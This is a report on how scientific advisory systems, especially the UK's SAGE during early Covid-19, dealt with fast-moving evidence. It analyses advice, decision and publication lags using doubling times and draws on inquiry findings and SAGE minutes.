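# How national scientific advisory systems handled fast-moving technologies before AI

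## What is a scientific advisory system, and how can its speed be judged?

A scientific advisory system is the set of people, committees and procedures through which a government obtains scientific advice. *Principles and Structures of Science Advice* (Gluckman, Quirion and colleagues, 2022) traces formal advice to the years after the Second World War, when governments wanted it mainly for defence. It later spread to the environment, social policy and new technology. Gluckman and colleagues distinguish "science for policy", which is evidence that helps a government make decisions, from "policy for science", which is running and funding research. This report uses "scientific advice" in the first sense.

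A committee that meets every few months can cope with evidence that changes every few years. The evidence on recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), gene editing, the early internet and strong encryption changed faster than that, at least for a time. Covid-19 is included with these cases, although it is not a technology, because the evidence about it changed within days and put advisers under more time pressure than any of the technologies did.

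### Kinds of adviser

The simplest arrangement is one person with access to the head of government. Harold Wilson appointed the UK's first chief scientific adviser, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, in 1966, according to *Government chief scientific adviser*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. No statute defines the job, and much of its value lies in access to the prime minister. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic among livestock, the adviser David King met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks. The drawback is that a single person can gain too much influence. According to Reillon (2015), *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the European Union*, health and environment groups made that complaint about the European Commission's chief scientific adviser in 2014. The Commission abolished the post that year and later gave the role to a group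 of seven.

A standing committee is permanent and can revise its advice as evidence changes. The UK has more than 70 scientific advisory committees and councils, including the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Under the government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), each should have a way to review its earlier advice when there are new findings. An emergency group, such as the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), serves for one crisis and then stands down.

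Governments also commission one-off studies, in which a national academy or commission writes a report and its authors then disband. The US National Academies' 2017 report on human genome editing is one example. Gluckman and colleagues doubt that academies working alone suit most policy questions, because they often have no one to agree on the question with officials and keep to the officials' timetable. The Council of Canadian Academies has been an intermediary body for this in Canada since 2005, but Gluckman and colleagues think even that model does not work when a crisis demands a rapid answer.

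A technology assessment office studies new technologies for a legislature. The European Parliament has had a panel for this work, called Science and Technology Options Assessment, since 1987. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Scientists sometimes offer advice without being asked. In 1975, biologists organised a meeting at Asilomar, California, to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. During Covid-19, some British scientists formed Independent SAGE to challenge the official advice. *Improve how science advice is provided to governments* (Pielke, 2023) calls such groups "shadow" advisers and describes their record as mixed. One in the Philippines helped decision-making, but others spread fringe views or presented a political agenda as science.

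These arrangements overlap. A chief adviser may chair an emergency group whose members also sit on standing committees. Much advice is never written down, and Gluckman and colleagues think that informal advice, such as a conversation or a comment on a draft, often has the most influence. Informal advice is harder to date, because a minister may have heard a warning days before anyone recorded it.

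### From evidence to decision

Suppose a laboratory publishes a finding that bears on public safety. An official has to notice it and ask experts about it, a step called commissioning. A standing committee with some control over its own agenda can also take up the matter without being asked. The experts then work out what is known and how certain it is, which Gluckman and colleagues call evidence synthesis. Where they can, they agree on a consensus statement, a single account of what they think that ideally includes their level of confidence. Someone then explains to ministers what the statement does and does not imply. Ministers weigh it against cost, law and public opinion before deciding.

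Time can go missing at any of these points. Three measures separate the losses:

- Advice lag is the time between evidence becoming available and official advice reflecting it.
- Decision lag is the time between advisers giving their advice and the government acting on it.
- Publication lag is the time between advisers giving their advice and the public being able to read it.

Economists split delays in monetary and fiscal policy in much the same way. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a US libertarian organisation, describes one lag before a problem shows up in statistics, another before policymakers act, and a third before their action affects jobs and output. Epidemics have a similar final delay. A lockdown that starts on Monday does not reduce hospital admissions on Tuesday, because people infected the week before are still falling ill. Advisers and ministers can allow for this delay but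 cannot shorten it.

The split matters because the delays have different causes and remedies. The Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis*, a report on the UK's handling of Covid-19 that draws on interviews with officials and SAGE members, credits SAGE with responding well under pressure. It describes chaotic decision-making at the top of government as the greater problem. A single figure for the total delay would hide that difference. However, advice lag can include delays the experts didn't cause, such as days lost because officials were slow to ask the question.

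Publication lag runs alongside the other two. Officials drafted the UK's current principles on scientific advice after the government dismissed David Nutt as chair of its drugs advisory council, according to the British Ecological Society's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Under the principles themselves (*Principles of scientific advice to government*, 2010), scientific advice should be public unless there is an overriding reason such as national security, and ministers should explain decisions that depart from it. Under the code of practice, committees should normally publish advice when they give it, and those that meet rarely should publish their minutes within three months. Three months is tolerable for most standing committees, but in an epidemic it would keep outside scientists from checking the reasoning until long after the decision. The code does provide for urgency,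 for example by letting a chair issue an interim statement shortly after a meeting.

### A yardstick for delay

A week's delay can be trivial or disastrous, depending on how fast the problem is growing. Doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, puts delays on a common scale. If a quantity starts at N and doubles every T days, then after D days it has reached N × 2^(D/T). The growth factor during the delay is therefore

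2^(D/T)

If the doubling time T is three days, a seven-day delay allows growth by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about 5. If T is five days, the factor is 2^(7/5), or about 2.6, which is roughly half as large.

| Delay | Doubling time 3 days | Doubling time 5 days | Doubling time 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 3 days | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 7 days | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 14 days | 25 | 7.0 | 1.4 |

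Only the ratio of D to T matters, so the formula works equally well in months or years. An 18-month study is slow if its subject doubles every six months, because the subject will have grown eightfold by the time the report appears. If the doubling time is ten years, the growth is about 11%, which hardly anyone would notice.

When infections grow exponentially, the effects of successive delays multiply. If infections double every three days, a four-day lag in advice multiplies them by 2.5 and a three-day lag in the decision doubles them, which together produce the same fivefold growth as any other seven-day delay. The later days add more infections. Starting from 100 infected people, the advice lag adds about 150 infections and the decision lag about 250, even though the decision took less time. Critics who count infections will therefore tend to blame whoever held the question last, so it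 is fairer to compare the lags in days or doublings.

Errors in T are also dangerous. Advisers who believe that T is five days when it is really three will expect 2.6-fold growth over a week but see fivefold growth. Their advice may then be timely but far too weak. The formula holds only while growth stays steady. Epidemics slow when people change their behaviour or when the virus runs out of people to infect, so multiplying out a delay of several months gives nonsense.

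### Why control comes too early or too late

The formula assumes that someone knows what is growing and why it matters, but with a new technology, often nobody does. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Later the harms are clear, but people and industries have come to depend on the technology, and control, in his words, "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

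For advisers, the dilemma means that a short advice lag is not enough. A committee may respond within a day and still have little to report, because the evidence that would settle the matter does not exist yet. Collingridge proposed remedies, including keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A system made of many small units, for instance, is easier to change than one that depends on a few large, specialised plants. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to skip these remedies.

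Experience since 1980 supports a weaker version of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares some forty years of cases by how much people knew about the risk and how much control they had. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as a prime example of his dilemma, turned out better than its critics feared. Accidents were hard to predict, but operators could build layers of backup at a fairly small number of sites. Recombinant DNA research is a third success in the article's account. Nobody could calculate the danger, but the research depended on public funding and a small community of scientists, so a halt was possible while experts studied the risk.

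That last verdict is open to doubt, as the article acknowledges. When so little is known, a good outcome may reflect good management or luck, and the record is not enough to determine which.

Technologies were harder to control when scientists had yet to discover how they caused harm. Chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, for example, were already in wide use when chemists found the problem. Control was also harder when the harm depended on how people chose to use a technology, or when the technology had no clear boundaries. The article places synthetic biology and artificial intelligence in this last group, because each name covers many activities with very different risks.

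Lawyers call a related difficulty the "pacing problem". In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technology is speeding up while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures become deadlocked, regulation becomes rigid, and courts take years. As a result, some technologies come under obsolete rules, and others escape meaningful oversight.

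Collingridge's problem is mostly that knowledge arrives late. The pacing problem remains even when the knowledge exists, so much of it shows up as decision lag. A US food law shows how long this lag can last. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. Researchers soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in some animal test if the dose was high enough. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the rule, and Congress did not revise it until 1996.

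Some people defend slowness because early rules can lock in the wrong version of a technology. Decisions can also come too early, as when US courts had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before researchers had collected adequate data.

### Limits of the yardstick

Fast advice can be wrong. Before the earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, the country's Major Risk Committee concluded that a large earthquake was unlikely. The committee did well on advice lag because it gave its view before the event. Prosecutors later charged its members with manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted six of the seven, but Reillon notes that the case raised the worry that scientists will be reluctant to serve. An adviser who fears a trial also has a reason to wait for more data, which lengthens the advice lag.

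It is fairer to measure an advisory system's speed from the date when independent sources began to agree, or when advisers had the key data, than from the date of an early paper that later proved right. At the time, that paper may have been one of several that disagreed. Even with the fairer starting point, two careful people can pick dates a week apart, and when a problem doubles every three days, that week can make the same response look fast or slow.

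Ministers, not advisers, make the decisions, and they answer to voters. According to the OECD's *Scientific Advice for Policy Making*, scientific evidence is rarely the only consideration in a policy decision. The dates alone do not show whether a long decision lag means that a government dithered or that it had to settle a real conflict between health, livelihoods and liberty.

The formula also cannot be used when a technology has no measurable doubling time, and even a good growth series may measure the wrong thing. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 sequences in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009, doubling about every 19 months. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fourfold during a three-year study. But the number of sequences shows how busy biologists were and gives very little indication of how dangerous their work was. Encryption is harder still to measure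 this way, because an algorithm is either public or not. In such cases, speed has to be judged by when the evidence appeared, when advisers reported it, when the government acted, and how much people had built on the technology by then.

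## How did SAGE produce its advice?

The UK government first convened SAGE for the swine flu pandemic of 2009. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the chief scientific adviser had set up his own science group, which met from March to November. In other crises before 2009, ministers heard from specialist committees, the chief scientific adviser or the chief medical officer, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, an explainer written during the Covid-19 pandemic. By 2020 the government had activated SAGE at least ten times, for events such as the 2010 volcanic ash cloud and the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury.

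Two inquiries shaped what people expected of a group like SAGE. Lord Phillips, who reported in 2000 on BSE, the cattle disease that spread to humans, concluded that the government had been wrong to reassure the public so firmly about beef. He wanted officials to be open about uncertainty. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu in 2010, asked for ministers to receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". These aims can conflict, because a unified statement is easy to act on but can hide the uncertainty Phillips wanted disclosed.

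*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on government decision-making, traces SAGE's consensus method to Hine's request. Heather Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, took evidence from many of the people who ran SAGE.

### From question to briefing

Under the UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), only COBR, the government's emergency committee, can activate SAGE, but the chief scientific adviser can call a "precautionary" meeting earlier. Patrick Vallance, who held the post during Covid-19, called one for 22 January 2020. The New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG) had already met about the new coronavirus on 13 January. NERVTAG is a standing committee, so nobody had to recruit its members first.

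SAGE met 105 times between 22 January 2020 and February 2022, or about once a week. More than 350 scientists contributed, most of them unpaid. Governments had previously used SAGE for short emergencies, and it was not designed for two years of continuous work.

Most questions came from officials. In the first months, they came mainly from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that supported COBR. From May 2020, a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office took over. Scientists could also start work without being asked, and much of the modellers' research began that way.

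SPI-M-O, the emergency arm of a standing committee on epidemic modelling, handled questions about the spread of infection. Teams from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and other universities compared their models there and challenged one another's results before SAGE saw them. SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists that the government had first convened in 2009 and brought back in February 2020, handled questions about behaviour. NERVTAG advised on the virus itself. The health department's protocol called for NERVTAG to stand down once an emergency began, but officials kept it running outside SAGE, and it took commissions from SAGE and from public health officials.

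Links between these groups were patchy. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, described its early connection with SPI-B as "non-existent". This was a weakness because epidemic models need assumptions about how people will behave. Most models held behaviour constant unless the government intervened, but people changed their habits greatly, often unpredictably.

The results then went to a SAGE meeting, which Vallance chaired with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Scientists attended as participants and debated the evidence. Officials from government departments attended as observers, who could ask questions but were not supposed to join the debate. Civil servants in the Government Office for Science wrote the minutes as a consensus statement, the two chairs signed them off, and the secretariat circulated them across government.

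Vallance and Whitty briefed the prime minister in person and were SAGE's only contact with decision-makers. Neither reported ministers' discussions back to the group. That kept political pressure away from the scientists, but it also left them unsure what had happened to their advice. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, told the inquiry that advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

The briefings were also hard to follow. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had struggled with "the whole concept of doubling times". A minister who doesn't understand doubling times will have trouble seeing why a few days matter, so prompt advice can still lead to a slow decision.

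### The price of agreement

Medley estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by "at most two calendar days". Infections that double every T days grow by a factor of 2^(D/T) in D days. In two days, 1,000 infections would therefore become about 1,590 if they doubled every three days, or about 1,320 if they doubled every five.

Hallett judged the delay worthwhile because it produced a view that several disciplines had tested. That seems right, although the two-day figure is one participant's estimate. The delay may have done less harm than that figure implies, since Vallance and Whitty could brief ministers orally before the minutes were finished, and it mattered only where ministers would have acted within those two days. But a 60% rise in infections is large, and the delay would not have been worthwhile if the consensus added little to what one good adviser could have said on the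 first day.

Badly framed questions may have taken up more time than reaching consensus did. Vallance said that the government's questions were often too detailed for the evidence, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Peter Horby, who chaired NERVTAG, found some of Public Health England's requests too broad, and Rubin called some of the early requests to SPI-B vague. The scientists often had to clarify what officials wanted, which delayed the advice.

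Departments also sent requests straight to SAGE's sub-groups. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the sub-group on environmental modelling, recalled "almost impossible timescales". In hindsight, Whitty thought it would have helped to have an early central clearing house where senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests.

The government's silence about its aims also delayed the advice, though less obviously. John Edmunds, a modeller on SPI-M-O, said the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he couldn't tell whether they were politically acceptable. Ministers could hardly commission detailed work on an option they had not yet considered, and the modellers spent less time on it because ministers had not raised it.

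Commissioning did improve. In the summer of 2020, officials set up a process to sort and track requests, and from December the head of the taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave the modellers a better idea of which policies were conceivable. The *Reflection and Recognition Discussion Summary* (2021) lists clear commissioning among the successes that more than 30 SAGE participants identified in September 2021. They said that quicker commissioning had left more time for research and improved its quality, but they still wanted more feedback from government and clearer policy objectives. They were judging their own system, but their account matches what they later told the inquiry.

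### Who was in the room

Vallance and Whitty chose the first invitees with the secretariat, partly from people who had worked on earlier emergencies such as Ebola. Vallance accepted that this favoured experts who were already "known". Leon Danon, a modeller on SPI-M-O, complained that people from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group, and thought a broader membership would have given more robust advice from the start.

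Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, said they relied on existing networks because nobody had time for a systematic search early in the pandemic, and only people who could free themselves from their day jobs could contribute much. Whitty warned that a group with every possible interest represented would become "impossibly large" and leave less room for argument. Hallett acknowledged this danger but still wanted a wider mix of disciplines and backgrounds. She proposed recruiting before the next emergency so that a wider search would not delay advice.

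The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had uneven access to SAGE. A Scottish public health official attended from the first meeting. The Welsh invitation went to a chief scientific adviser whose job did not cover health, so no Welsh representative attended until 11 February 2020. Northern Ireland was not invited to the first meeting and had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for its ministers until 27 April, when its health department's chief scientific adviser set one up after returning from sick leave.

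### The argument over consensus

Consensus minutes gave ministers a short summary but left out minority opinions, so someone who read only the minutes could easily have thought that all the experts agreed. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh who sat on SPI-M-O, thought that a single agreed account gives ministers too few options and so steers them towards a particular policy. He also said that minority views did not always reach ministers or officials.

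Whitty called this a "potential weakness" but argued that the minutes were only one channel. He and Vallance tried to describe the range of opinion in their briefings, and departmental observers heard the arguments for themselves. Hallett pointed out that the briefings helped only the people who attended them or saw a good note afterwards. She also doubted whether observers felt able to challenge the minutes.

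Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, offered a stronger defence of consensus. He expected that a prime minister who received several conflicting opinions would ask which expert to believe, and then decide based on one person's view. Consensus was meant to prevent that. Johnson could still seek dissent elsewhere, and in September 2020 he met scientists who disagreed with the official advice.

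Van-Tam's argument works against giving ministers many rival opinions, but it is much weaker against a single statement that also records how confident the group is and why some members disagree. SAGE occasionally attached confidence ratings to its conclusions, and Whitty told the inquiry that it should have done so consistently from the beginning. Under the 2024 guidance, SAGE should report how many experts agree, why the others differ and what causes the uncertainty. That would address much of Woolhouse's complaint if the chairs keep reporting these things when they are short of time.

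On balance, Hallett favoured consensus advice. She concluded that SAGE "did work well", gave high-quality advice under sustained pressure and needed no fundamental change. In future, she wanted the minutes to state levels of confidence and the reasons for uncertainty, and advisers to set out a range of options. Her verdict is mainly about the quality of the advice, so SAGE could still have been late on a particular question.

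### Secrecy and Independent SAGE

For the first months of the pandemic, outsiders could not check SAGE's reasoning, although ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science". Minutes were normally published only after a crisis had ended, and the Cabinet Office had the final say. Vallance pressed for publication. The government released a first set of papers on 20 March 2020. On 4 May it named the participants who had agreed to be identified, and on 29 May it published the minutes of every meeting so far.

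The minutes of the first meeting were published 128 days after it took place, even though the government's principles had favoured open scientific advice since 2010. Hallett reports that after that, minutes and papers normally appeared within two weeks, unless ministers were still considering the policy or publication would threaten national security. The Institute for Government described a looser target of one month, which the government did not always meet. The Scottish government's Covid-19 advisory group published summaries from the outset but no full minutes until November 2020. Northern Ireland's group never published its minutes.

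Many SAGE participants suffered abuse once their names were public. Whitty wanted advice to be published by default, but he warned that threats could discourage good people from serving.

The secrecy also led to a rival group, Independent SAGE, one of the "shadow" groups described earlier. It was convened by David King, the chief scientific adviser during the foot-and-mouth epidemic. Susan Michie, a psychologist who sat on both SPI-B and the new group, said that the main reason for creating it was secrecy about SAGE's membership and papers. Independent SAGE held its first meeting in public on 4 May 2020, the same day that the government released the SAGE names. In Research Professional News' *Former chief scientist David King says the government seems to be listening*, King said that his group was making the government more open. The group may well have added pressure, but the first SAGE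 papers had come out six weeks before its first meeting, and Vallance was already pushing for more.

By December 2023, Independent SAGE had produced 62 reports and 139 live-streamed briefings, according to its own account, *Who are we?*. It ran no modelling programme and, when it used models, most often took them from SPI-M. It therefore gave a second, public interpretation of much the same evidence, usually faster than the official minutes had initially come out. The BMJ, a medical journal, counted more than 85,000 media citations of the group and reported criticism of its confrontational style, its mixing of science with politics and its ties to an activist group.

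### The government's response

Ministers broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations in their formal reply to her report, published on 25 March (UK Government, 2026). Under one change that was already in place, the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will be invited to observe SAGE from the start of any emergency, and may become full participants depending on its nature.

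Hallett also wanted a register of experts from across the UK, with regular open calls for applicants. The Government Office for Science already had a register and promised to refresh its selection methods during 2026, partly to increase diversity. It made open calls only a "longer-term ambition" because officials worried about the number of applications and the work of assessing them. Officials will also keep choosing some experts at short notice. This is sensible, since no register can cover every emergency, but it could easily bring back recruitment through personal networks under pressure.

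The government's response hedged most on publication. Hallett asked for routine release of scientific, economic and social advice at the earliest opportunity, with limited exceptions. The government said it would "endeavour" to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, and under the 2024 guidance the secretariat publishes them "as and when appropriate". The response made no specific promise to publish economic advice, and it left the government of the day to weigh the risks of disclosure against factors that include public opinion. A future government could cite that wording to justify repeating much of the secrecy of early 2020.

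Hallett's proposed terms of appointment would cover scientists' responsibilities, the likely time commitment, payment for time away from their normal jobs, and support with wellbeing and security. The Government Office for Science said that participants already received guidance on most of this, and promised to review the terms by 2027. It also promised guidance on when universities, companies and other employers might receive compensation for staff who spend long periods on SAGE, but did not commit to payment.

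Hallett put her advice on commissioning and confidence ratings in the body of her report, outside the numbered recommendations. The government passed such points to its policy teams "for consideration", without setting a deadline. But it had already proposed in January 2025 that advisory groups should have more freedom to set their own agendas and receive feedback from officials.

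## Did SAGE keep pace with the evidence before the first lockdown?

SAGE saw early that the new virus could overwhelm hospitals, but it underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing until about the day of the first lockdown. In the first half of March 2020, ministers introduced restrictions at roughly the pace SAGE proposed, so most of the delay in that fortnight came from SAGE's advice. SAGE and ministers share responsibility more evenly for the delay in February and in the week after 16 March.

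### From the first meeting to community spread

When SAGE first met about the virus on 22 January, the scientists already believed that China had many more cases than it had reported. Wuhan could not keep up with testing and China had just changed its case definition, according to the minutes, *Precautionary SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (WN-CoV)* (2020). SAGE therefore could not produce a reliable "reasonable worst case", the worst outcome that planners think might realistically happen. Two days later the health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the first COBR meeting on the virus, and Whitty then told the public that the risk remained low, according to the Health Foundation's *Government holds first COBR meeting on 2019-nCoV* (2020).

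In *Science and policy in extremis* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Birch reconstructed SAGE's reasoning from its minutes and papers. SAGE adapted its worst case from a plan for pandemic influenza. It assumed that the virus would infect 80% of the population in about nine weeks and kill 1% of those infected, about 520,000 people. By 26 February, SAGE had drafted a warning that demand for hospital beds would probably exceed supply well before the peak in this scenario.

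Ministers made little use of the warning, and Hallett called February a "lost month" (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). SAGE contributed to this by advising in February that mass testing was not feasible and, on 18 February, that contact tracing would stop being useful once the virus was spreading steadily in the UK.

The virus was probably spreading steadily by 2 March, according to SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). Later modelling that Birch cites suggests that 20,000 to 28,000 people in England had caught it by then. Eight days later, SAGE estimated that there were only 5,000 to 10,000 cases in the whole UK (*SAGE 14 minutes*, 2020).

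On 5 March SAGE still saw no scientific grounds to move away from containment, the attempt to stop the virus by finding and isolating each case. At the same meeting it noted that some intensive-care patients had no link to travel, which suggested community spread (*SAGE 13 minutes*, 2020). Hallett found that containment had failed by 12 March, and that the scientists did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. But she also criticised Whitty, who did not want the UK to be the first country to give up containment (Pym, *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*).

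SAGE's timetable was slow. On 5 March it supported isolating people with symptoms and their households within one to two weeks, and shielding older and vulnerable people about two weeks after that. On 10 March it tied these steps to the number of patients in intensive care. It expected that number to reach 100, the first trigger, within ten days, with household isolation and shielding following one to three weeks later. Under that plan, shielding could have started as late as 10 April.

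### The last ten days

On 12 March the government asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week. The next day SAGE learned that the data behind its models were five to seven days old. It concluded that the UK had more cases than SAGE had thought, but that the epidemic was on broadly the same trajectory. Community testing ended the same day, which made the spread harder to see.

Two versions of the 13 March minutes exist, and they differ in urgency. The published *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) recommend starting household isolation and shielding "soon", provided that officials can do them well and fairly. The version that the Inquiry released, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), recommends starting them "as soon as practical". A minister could reasonably have read the first as permission to wait a few days.

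SAGE's advice changed on Monday 16 March. The *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020) record that it now saw clear evidence for introducing additional social distancing as soon as possible. Ministers announced household quarantine and voluntary social distancing that day. SPI-M-O also wanted schools to close, but SAGE asked for more modelling and backed closure only on 18 March. That day it also judged that closing leisure venues and indoor workplaces would be among the most effective further steps (*SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020). Schools closed on 20 March. Ministers closed pubs and restaurants the same day and ordered people to stay at home on 23 March.

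Decisions that week came between a few hours and five days after the formal advice. Whitty nevertheless told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he did not think all parts of Downing Street had grasped the urgency equally. He pointed out that the reported numbers were still small in mid-March, but they were a poor guide to the danger because they were doubling every few days.

### How fast was the epidemic doubling?

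Vallance said the advice changed because the doubling time had turned out to be shorter than SAGE thought. He told MPs in July 2020 that the modellers had seen it fall to three days in mid-March, and that SAGE had then called for the remaining measures as soon as possible. He told the Inquiry that the new understanding came over the weekend of 14 and 15 March. James Annan, a climate modeller, compared these statements with the minutes in a letter to the Inquiry, posted on his blog julesandjames (2023), and argued that SAGE did not correct its estimate until 23 March.

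The documents can settle much of this. SAGE's minutes contain estimates for 16, 18 and 23 March, the last in the *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020). SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) gives the modellers' figure for 20 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published extracts that include a paper Whitty wrote for the prime minister on 18 March. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College modeller who sat on SAGE, gave his own figure to the ITV journalist Robert Peston, who reported it in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?* (2020).

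| Date | Who gave the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | SAGE, draft planning assumptions | 4 to 6 days |
| 16 March | SAGE | 5 to 6 days |
| 17 March | Ferguson, to Peston | 4.3 days |
| 18 March | SAGE | 5 to 7 days |
| 18 March | Whitty, to the prime minister | 5 to 6 days |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O, for intensive-care cases | 3 to 5 days |
| 23 March | SAGE, for intensive-care patients | 3 to 4 days |

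Annan is right about the doubling time. SAGE had not adopted a three-day figure by 16 March, and its estimate two days later was, if anything, longer. Vallance told viewers on 16 March to expect a doubling every five days or so. He might have briefed ministers privately on a faster rate, but Whitty's paper makes that unlikely. The *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023) describes the minutes as real-time records of the formal advice, so they are a fair test by his own standard.

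Vallance is right that SAGE changed its mind about the size of the epidemic at about that time. On 10 March it thought the UK had up to 10,000 cases in total, and by 16 March it thought there might be that many new cases a day. It also estimated on 10 March that the UK was four to five weeks behind Italy, and cut this to two to four weeks on 18 March. Annan suggests that Vallance confused two weekends. It seems at least as likely that he merged two corrections, one to the size of the epidemic and a later one to its speed.

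The two errors were connected. Data that are five to seven days old understate total infections by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 if infections double every five days, and by a factor of 3.2 to 5.0 if they double every three days. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than previously estimated. That fits a three-day doubling time better than a five-day one, although untested cases could also explain the gap.

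Later modelling also supports the shorter doubling time. Birch cites estimates of 20,000 to 28,000 infections in England by 2 March and 1.9 to 2.3 million by 23 March. That is six to seven doublings in 21 days, or one every 3.1 to 3.5 days.

It would be unfair to measure SAGE's delay from when a scientist first suggested faster growth, because published estimates still disagreed in February. On 8 March François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, also thought that infections were doubling every six to seven days. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to confirmation of 67 new cases in the UK*, he attributed most of any faster rise in reported cases to extra testing. Good hospital data were also scarce. The NHS began using a new reporting system over the weekend of 14 and 15 March, and SAGE still found its trends hard to analyse on 18 March. Part of the delay in advice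 therefore came from the delay in getting good data. Even so, SAGE next met three days after SPI-M-O's shorter estimate of the doubling time, which was long enough for infections to double.

The difference mattered for policy because an epidemic doubling every three days would grow fivefold in the week from 16 to 23 March, about twice as much as advisers who assumed a five-day doubling time would have expected. Actual growth that week was probably less than fivefold, because people had begun to stay at home.

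Whitty's paper of 18 March shows why the doubling time mattered. London had about 800 intensive-care beds, with Covid patients in just over 100 of them, so three doublings would fill the rest. If the number doubled every five days, that would take 15 days. New measures take two to three weeks to reduce admissions, so prompt action might just have helped in time. If the number doubled every three days, the beds would fill in nine days, too soon for any new measure to prevent it. On 20 March, SPI-M-O similarly told SAGE that it expected London to run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if ministers acted that day.

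Annan goes further and says that SAGE entirely supported the government's gradual approach on 16 and 18 March, which is a little too strong. On 16 March SAGE warned that it could not be sure the planned measures would be enough, and two days later it said that any further measures would work better if introduced early. But SAGE did not ask for a compulsory lockdown in the minutes of either meeting.

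### Why suppression came into view so late

A longer doubling time made waiting look less risky, and until 16 March SAGE also wanted to wait because it feared that stopping the virus completely in the spring would leave most people without immunity, leading to a larger wave that would hit the NHS in the autumn. On 13 March it was unanimous that complete suppression would cause a second peak. It preferred to slow the virus and move the peak towards the summer. Vallance denied that this was a "herd immunity strategy". Birch accepts that the label was unwelcome but argues that immunity through widespread infection was central to the plan.

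The plan depended on restrictions happening only once and lasting 13 to 17 weeks, as SAGE expected. SAGE's draft of 4 March also assumed that no vaccine or effective treatment would arrive in time. John Edmunds told the Inquiry that modellers held back from studying lockdowns because they did not know whether politicians would accept one. Leaving lockdowns out of the models made the alternatives look better than they were.

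On 16 March, Imperial College's Report 9, by Ferguson and colleagues, compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic, with suppression, which makes it shrink. Under mitigation, demand for critical care in the reasonable worst case would still be at least eight times the supply. Under suppression, the government would bring in strict measures, including school closures, and repeat them whenever cases rose sharply. The team projected that schools would be shut about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which could take 18 months or more. They concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

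Many people remember Report 9 for its forecast of overwhelmed hospitals, an outcome SAGE had expected since February. Birch thinks the new element was the policy of repeated, prolonged closure, of which he found no earlier sign in SAGE's published papers. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, says officials discussed something similar on the evening of 13 March. If so, Report 9 made official a change that had begun a few days earlier.

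Critics including the philosophers Robert Northcott and Eric Winsberg argued that the model's assumptions were too tentative to justify such a drastic recommendation. Birch replies that several models, as well as reports from Wuhan and Lombardy, pointed to the same danger. This reply is convincing about hospitals but less so about suppression, because only the model showed how well repeated closures might work.

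SAGE was right to expect a second wave, as a defender of the original plan can point out. Official deaths rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021. But vaccination began in December 2020, and Birch notes that even this wave left the population far short of herd immunity. An epidemic that ran its course without vaccines would have been much larger.

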